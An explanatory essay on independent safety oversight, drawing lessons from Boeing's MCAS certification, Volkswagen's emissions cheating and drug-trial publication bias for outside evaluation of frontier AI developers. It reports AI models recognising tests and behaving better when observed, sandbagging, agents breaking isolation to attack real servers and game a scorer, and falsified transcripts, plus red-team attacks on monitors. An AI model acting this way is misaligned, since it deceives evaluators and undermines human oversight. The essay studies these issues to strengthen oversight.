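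Defenders also cite the safety record. In testimony published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA said that the risk of a fatal US airline accident had fallen by 94% since 1997, with one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over ten years. A system that routinely passed dangerous designs could hardly have produced that record. But pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to it, and many of the aircraft in service dated from before Boeing could choose its own representatives. The figures also exclude the two MAX crashes, because both involved foreign airlines.

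After the crashes, the Transportation Secretary asked a committee of experts to review the process. The Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) supported delegation and recommended improving it.

### How MCAS got through

For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines to a 1967 design and had to mount them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise further when it was already high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

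The worse the possible effects of a system's failure, the more reliable the system must be. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. A sensor that gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours would be just reliable enough to control MCAS alone if that failure is major, but its false readings would be 100 times too frequent if the failure is hazardous.

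The severity depended on how quickly pilots reacted. Boeing observed that pilots typically reacted in about 4 seconds, but in November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but never told the FAA. Four authorised representatives knew about it and apparently didn't tell the FAA, since no rule required them to. The Safety Board also found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't face the extra alarms that a real crew would.

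Boeing also played down how new MCAS was. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, because calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did this in some of the information it gave the FAA.

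In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing changed its MCAS software to act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. About three hours after programme leaders approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who didn't know about the redesign agreed. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the two steps.

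According to Kitroeff and colleagues, Boeing's engineers judged the new version no riskier, assuming that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. The company never sent the FAA an updated safety assessment, and the rules didn't require one.

Some representatives asked the right questions, but none of their concerns reached the FAA. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. That same month, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was no real violation of a requirement.

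The FAA had planned to approve the main safety analyses covering MCAS without delegating them, but in December 2016 it delegated approval of the stabiliser analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the analysis of the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the MAX two months later. The certification had produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the aircraft, none of them specifically about MCAS.

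Conflicts of interest explain only part of this failure. The FAA's own flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the department's inspector general that they hadn't known about it (AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021)). A fully independent representative might also have believed the wrong answer about the sensor. The 10-second test is stronger evidence of a problem with internal checkers, because the representatives had the result and only needed to pass it on.

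### The figures people quote

According to the House report, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91, or 87%, by November 2016. People often cite 96% for the MAX, but that figure comes from an unnamed FAA official, who told Kitroeff and colleagues how much of its own work Boeing was certifying by 2018, after the FAA had certified the MAX. Neither percentage is a good measure of risk, since a count gives a minor plan the same weight as one for the flight controls.

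The House report does confirm two other figures, from Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it. The report describes the 39% inconsistently, saying in one place that they had experienced pressure and in another that they had perceived potential pressure. The survey figures are Boeing's own, although Republicans on the committee called the whole report "partisan" (Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*).

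### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation and addressed several of the weaknesses that had affected MCAS.

| Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose representatives, and the FAA could veto them | The manufacturer still chooses, but the FAA must approve each new representative |
| Representatives went through Boeing's managers and advisers | Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may forbid direct contact, and the FAA assigns advisers to representatives |
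| Representatives had little protection from pressure | The FAA can fine supervisors who interfere with representatives, and whistleblower protection covers manufacturers' employees |
| Boeing didn't have to report the MCAS redesign in full | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including later changes |
| The FAA delegated the MCAS analyses without testing the assumed reaction times | The FAA must review assumptions about human behaviour before delegating findings on critical design features |

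The disclosure rule and the review of assumptions would probably have helped most with MCAS, because they give the FAA the missing facts even if no representative speaks up. The changes to how representatives are appointed are more modest, since representatives still depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers.

In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure adequate independence. The Act was two months old, so the finding mostly concerned the earlier system. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain open. One is to update the rule for certifying new technology in an old design, an issue that was central to the MAX.

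The FAA also promised to teach Boeing's managers about undue pressure and to clarify what representatives must tell the agency directly, according to AviationPros' *FAA Response to 737 MAX Crash Report Preserves Boeing’s Big Role*.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first.

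Later evidence suggests that the pressure continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations in the months around January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off an aircraft that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The total proposed fine is less than a tenth of what an airline typically pays for one 737 MAX, so it may not deter a company that is late with many deliveries.

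### Boeing's powers in 2026

Boeing still has its delegated authority, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but in September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with the two taking alternate weeks. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has been able to issue them for all new aircraft of both types, according to FAA (2026). Airways points out that these certificates cover individual aircraft, and that the decision doesn't mean Boeing is certifying the designs again.

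The FAA based its decision on eight months in which production quality findings were comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. The two alternated weeks, which makes the comparison fairer than a before-and-after one because the same factories were building the aircraft throughout. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that its own authority depended on them, so its inspectors may have been stricter than they will be in an ordinary year. The results also don't show how well Boeing's representatives would judge a new system like MCAS.

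### What makes an internal checker useful

Internal checkers can catch problems early. A Boeing representative asked about the single sensor 15 months before the FAA certified the MAX, while an outsider reading the finished paperwork might never have thought to ask. Such concerns still need a way to reach people outside the company.

Suppose a driverless shuttle developer's engineers notice 80% of serious faults but report only half of those to the city's regulator, so the regulator learns of 40% of the faults from them. An outside laboratory also notices 40% and reports them all. If the two miss faults independently, the regulator learns of 64% from at least one of them. If protections then persuade the engineers to report 90% of what they notice, the regulator learns of 72% from them and 83% from the two together.

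To get that improvement, the regulator would need a say in the engineers' hiring, firing and pay, so that the developer couldn't easily punish one for reporting a fault. The engineers would need a confidential way to contact the regulator, and a duty to report any test that contradicts an assumption in the safety analysis, even if it breaks no rule. The regulator should also recheck a random sample of their approvals.

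The outside laboratory is still necessary even with these protections. Engineers who have worked with the designers for years tend to share their assumptions, and the public has little reason to trust a company's employees when they say its product is safe. But the laboratory has to do its own tests. If it only reads the files the engineers send, a fault missing from the files will probably escape both checks.

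An outsider can also give in to the developer. FAA engineers wanted Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, but their managers sided with the company, partly because the programme was already far along. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

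AI companies' safety teams have the same advantage of early access, since they can test unfinished models and talk to the people training them. But they have less formal independence than Boeing's representatives, because they don't act for a regulator and no regulator approves their appointment. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, an internal group advises the company's leadership on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and leadership may reject the advice. OpenAI can also dismiss safety staff, as it did with three researchers in October 2026 for reasons they dispute.

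A law modelled on the 2020 Act could give some of these employees a formal duty to a regulator and the right to contact it without their employer's permission. The regulator would need enough specialists of its own to understand their reports. A shortage of specialists was one of the FAA's main reasons for delegating.

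## What the evaluator is allowed to see and test

Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react to an MCAS failure, but the FAA didn't know. Outside evaluators are usually in the FAA's position. They can't weigh evidence that nobody shows them, so their conclusions can cover only what they had access to.

An evaluator watching the driverless shuttle from the kerb can count how often it stops for pedestrians, but could wait months for a child to step out from behind a van. With access to a shuttle and a closed track, the evaluator can stage that crossing 299 times. Even if the shuttle stops every time, it may still be unsafe, because a remote operator may have been braking whenever the software was slow to react. The evaluator would have to visit the control room or talk to someone who works there to find out.

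### Levels of access in AI

Access to AI models ranges from using the product as any customer does to working among the developer's staff.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can find out | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What any customer can make the product do | That unreleased models are no more dangerous |
| A test interface to a finished model | How the model answers thousands of test questions, often before release | That the company will release the same model |
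| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | That this version has all the model's abilities |
| The model's internals | Why the model behaves as it does, and whether it recognises tests | That the company uses the model as it describes |
| Documents, staff and live systems | Whether the company's monitoring and security work as described | That nobody is hiding a document or a system |

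A test interface lets the evaluator's own software send questions to the model and record the answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations have worked this way. One weakness is that models refuse dangerous requests. If a model won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to answer or only refusing. The difference matters if someone later steals the model or gets round its safeguards, so some developers also give evaluators access to a version that doesn't refuse.

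An evaluator with access to a model's internals can inspect the calculations that produce its answers. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that evaluators should establish why a model behaves as it does as well as how it behaves. A model that refuses because it has learned not to cause harm will probably keep refusing in new situations, while one that refuses because it has spotted a test may not.

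Developers can also share a model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. They usually hide these notes from customers. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), much of what researchers know about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) comes from them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and the models' raw chains of thought.

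Documents and interviews can reveal things about a developer that no model test would. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews let an evaluator ask about what the documents leave out, but the developer still decides which documents to hand over.

An evaluator may have only some of these kinds of access, and time can matter as much as any of them. Some evaluators have had less than a week with a model before its release, and others more than 20 working days. If an evaluator has five days and finds a faulty test on the fourth, it may not have time to fix and rerun it.

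### What each assurance level leaves on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the evaluator checks a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. The evaluator has to trust that this information is accurate and leaves out nothing important. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

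AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, the evaluator sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. It might, for example, compare what managers say about monitoring with the monitoring records, but it would still have to trust that nobody had falsified the records.

At AAL-3, the evaluator takes even less for granted, but it still can't rule out that the company has deceived it about something important. It could rule this out only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level technically or organisationally feasible yet.

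Ruling out deception is hard because it means proving a negative. An evaluator can confirm that the software in one shuttle matches the software it tested. But to show that the developer has no other version, the evaluator would have to search every vehicle and computer the developer owns, and the developer could make a new copy in seconds. Employee-like access doesn't solve this problem, since a company can also mislead its own employees.

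### Products that recognise a test

An evaluator can test the real product in its own laboratory and still get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently there than in normal use. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel cars.

To certify a car's emissions, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The driven wheels turn, but nobody has to steer. In the United States, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software tracked steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car used its full pollution controls. Otherwise it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

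In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The group hoped to show European regulators that diesels built for America's stricter limits were clean. The engineers rented or borrowed the cars, fitted them with portable measuring equipment and drove them around California, and one of them to Seattle and back. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, passed when tested on rollers at California's state laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

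Outsiders had found the discrepancy by testing three cars on the road, but their results didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because hills, traffic and cold weather can all raise emissions. The company blamed technical problems and recalled almost 500,000 cars. California's regulator then retested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road, and that their emissions also rose in a laboratory test that departed from the official sequence. It took regulators with the power to block sales to get an admission. US regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

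Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer's model may give an evaluator misleading results. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Chen, Ghersengorin, Conitzer and colleagues argue that evaluations will stay informative about real use only if they account for the possibility that models understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

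Some models already recognise tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test-recognition rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its attempts. Some models looked for the file containing the grading program. These rates may be too low, since a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its notes. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also reported that suppressing this awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour and inducing it led to less. This is more worrying than the rates because it suggests that some good behaviour in tests occurs only because the model knows it is being tested.

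Suppose a model would secretly disobey its instructions in 2% of tasks. An evaluator running 299 tests would have a 99.8% chance of catching it at least once. If the model recognises nine in ten of them as tests and behaves well in those, the chance drops to 45%. If it recognises all of them, running more tests won't help.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals for this reason. They can then look for signs that the model recognises the test but doesn't write this down, or suppress the recognition and repeat the test, much as California's regulator changed the test sequence on the rollers. But altering a model's internals can disturb its other behaviour, so a worse result may be a side effect of the change.

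### Choosing the sample and the moment

Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise or prepare for by taking some of the choices away from the developer.

Evaluators can pick their own samples. The West Virginia engineers didn't get their cars from Volkswagen, so the company had no chance to prepare the cars. In AI, an evaluator can draw a random sample from the logs of a developer's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers on their own. If 1% of the logs contain something alarming, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such log, but a sample of 300 picked by the developer may include none.

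Evaluators can also arrive unannounced, as Gujarat's back-checkers did, so that nobody has time to hide problems. US nuclear rules also bar a reactor operator's staff from alerting their colleagues when a government inspector arrives, unless the inspector asks them to. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option for AI. An evaluator who works at the company every day gets much of the same benefit, because it is harder for the developer to stay on its best behaviour for months than for an afternoon.

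Evaluators can also measure the product in real use. Since September 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road, using portable equipment, as well as the laboratory test, although at first the road limit was 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The AI equivalent is to study records of what models did in ordinary work, when nothing in particular suggested a test.

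Evaluators need staged tests as well as evidence from real use. Measuring a car's exhaust on the motorway adds hardly any danger, but nobody should connect an AI model to a real power grid to find out whether the model would attack it. Rare behaviour might also not appear in months of ordinary logs. Staged tests have to be realistic enough that the model treats them as ordinary work.

### Working inside the developer

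Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's controls and procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model it runs.

Embedded assessments are meant to cover these risks. Charnock and colleagues define the evaluator's access as comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend. They call METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously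 unknown vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also found new vulnerabilities.

Attacking a system gives unusually clear evidence, because the attacker either gets past the monitor or doesn't. But an attack tests only the parts of the system it targets, and finding several weaknesses in three weeks suggests that there are more.

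### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's real servers. OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood to investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

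METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

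OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

The original plan gave METR's investigators only two days on the premises. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents knew about the attack and took no part. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied transcripts from nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. The investigators could then estimate that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack had quickly joined in. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding.

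The team still couldn't retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to request it. It also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also been involved in the incident.

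Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but it couldn't rule out more skilful cases it had missed.

The report is good evidence of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, the week that nearly all the data came from, especially because OpenAI gave the investigators raw reasoning and answered their questions. It doesn't show whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards or responded well, because the investigators had agreed not to examine either.

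### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei wrote that they would verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support.

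Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that pledge without giving anyone employee-like access.

In October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. METR was already studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), that assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

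The access affected what METR could conclude. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

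For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the wider assessment, however, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

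OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". They will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls, during training and internal use as well as in tests.

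According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December to work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and a selection of the company's alignment tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-like access, although it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

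NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge.

Under one of its terms, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This term would be worth copying elsewhere because if a developer refuses to show its monitoring logs, for example, readers can learn of the refusal without learning any secrets.

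### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Details of how a company trains its models could save a rival months of work, and an evaluator who works on the premises may come across them by accident.

Having the same evaluators at several companies adds to the worry, because even a careful employee can't forget what they learned at one company before starting work at another. METR, for example, is now one of the evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research sees sharing evaluators as an advantage, because one group can build up expertise in detecting scheming and use it at many developers.

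Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take off the premises, vetting them, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. They also argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing because the developer's physical security still protects sensitive systems.

Evaluators also take their own precautions to protect confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the incidents show that a small nonprofit can be a target.

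Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need secrecy too, because their unpublished test questions would be worthless if a developer trained its model on them. Keeping the questions secret could be difficult for Transluce, whose staff will work on devices that OpenAI provides.

These concerns justify strict control over what information evaluators take off the developer's premises more than limits on what they can see there. A developer already trusts many employees with its secrets, and any of them could leave for a rival. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. A general appeal to confidentiality wouldn't be enough under that rule.

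### Inspectors who stay

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. US examiners have a legal right to examine all the affairs of a national bank and to question its officers under oath. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the operator must by law give them an office and the same immediate access as its own employees. Unlike banks and nuclear plants, AI companies can end the arrangement if they dislike a report, because their evaluators are there by agreement.

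Regular examination seems to restrain banks. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a natural experiment from 1983, when a regulator of American savings institutions moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff didn't move, and examinations became less frequent. Institutions in that district then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere. This supports frequent examination by people with legal powers, which AI evaluators don't have.

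Stationing inspectors at a plant doesn't guarantee that they will notice a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years the damage was developing.

Inspectors may also grow too close to the people they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. In his 2009 report, Beim described examiners who deferred to the banks, and one person told him that they had seen this begin within three weeks of starting the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to limit familiarity by moving resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most.

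Most AI evaluators' stays have lasted weeks or months, so friendships from before the assessment are probably a bigger problem for now than those formed during it. Wanting to be invited back can influence evaluators even on a short visit. In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. It said it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

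If evaluators do begin to stay with a developer for years, they could rotate their staff while the organisation keeps its knowledge of that developer. A large regulator can do that easily, but METR would need to find six more people with the right skills, and many of the candidates already work for the developers.

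## Who decides what is published and who must act on it

Evaluators who work inside a developer learn much more than they can tell the public. If the developer controls what they study, when they report, or what the report says, even an accurate evaluation can mislead the public.

Suppose a laboratory finds that the driverless shuttle brakes for at least 99% of pedestrians in dry daylight but only 90% at dusk. The developer could have prevented that finding by leaving dusk out of the contract. It could also withhold the report until the shuttles are on the street, or remove the dusk results and release the rest. The remaining results would be true but would still mislead the city about the shuttle.

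Wording can have the same effect. Brinsa reports that METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The public version put the figure at less than two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In an earlier report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 surveyed staff believed its model Claude Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* points out that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR couldn't tell how much pressure they had felt.

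### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) measured how much selective publication can distort the evidence on a product. Companies that want a drug approved in the United States must give the FDA the results of their trials, including unfavorable ones. Turner's team took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, and searched medical journals for each trial.

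| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive instead | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 74 trials, 23 (31%) never appeared in a journal. The FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive, but 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive. The average benefit over a placebo looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

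On the full data, each drug still worked better than a placebo, but by less than the published results suggested. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had withheld the unfavorable results or the journals had rejected them. Either way, the regulator had all the results, while the doctors who prescribed the drugs had mostly the favorable ones.

### Declaring a study before anyone knows the result

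The main remedy in medicine is to publicly register a trial and the outcome it will measure before the trial starts. Leading journals began to require this in 2005. A 2007 US law requires most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage to be registered, and the results of many to be posted within a year of finishing. Registration lets outsiders see when a result is missing, though it doesn't stop anyone from withholding one.

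Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but for years the FDA fined nobody. Researchers also change what they measure. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found that only nine fully matched the outcomes specified in advance.

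Reporting has improved somewhat. Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison with four newer drugs. Of the 15 trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable, journals had published seven accurately and two as positive, and six were unpublished. Seven of 15 is much better than the three of 36 in the earlier comparison, but with so few drugs it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from registration.

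No law requires anyone to register an AI evaluation. Apollo Research has come close to voluntarily registering its planned work at OpenAI by announcing the four claims it will assess and promising two reports. If only one report appears, people will know to ask about the other. A register of all such evaluations, listing the question and expected date of each, would cost very little and reveal no trade secrets.

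### The terms of a publication agreement

Evaluators usually let the developer read a draft before publication, which helps both sides get the facts right. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review on 25 February 2026. Anthropic revised its own report, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. An appendix to the review lists the dropped criticisms, so readers can judge whether Anthropic fixed the problems or METR gave way.

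The shuttle developer should be able to demand corrections only to factual errors, such as the laboratory testing last year's braking software by mistake. If the developer objects to "unreliable" simply because it dislikes the word, the laboratory can hear the objection and still keep the word.

Grounds for redaction are harder to limit. Attack instructions and real trade secrets are good reasons to remove a passage. "Confidential" is a much looser ground, because nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company is confidential. It also matters whether the developer has to approve disclosure or object to it. Under an approval rule, a fact stays secret until the developer agrees to release it, whereas under a redaction rule the developer has to object to keep it secret. METR used an approval rule for the risk report it compiled with four developers in early 2026. It first wrote each developer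 a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose.

Delaying a report can be useful when it describes a security hole the developer hasn't fixed yet. But if the shuttle's software changes every two months and the developer can delay a report by 90 days, the developer can always reply that the report describes an old version. AI models change about as quickly. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR finished its review, so the review could not have influenced the decision to release it.

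The most important contract term is the one that determines who has the final say over the text. In the late 1980s the drug company Boots paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. Dong found them interchangeable. The contract barred publication without the company's written consent, and in January 1995 Dong withdrew the paper shortly before it was due to appear in *JAMA*. Patients and insurers kept paying extra for the brand for two more years before the paper was published in 1997.

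Readers seldom learn when a sponsor has the right to control a trial's publication. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) looked at the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials in Denmark. In half of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these restrictions.

An evaluator can at least state what the developer removed and whether the removal affects the conclusion. When readers asked about METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions were details of a checklist that OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of them had changed METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to trust the evaluator on this, but lying about redactions is riskier for an evaluator than not mentioning them.

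### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

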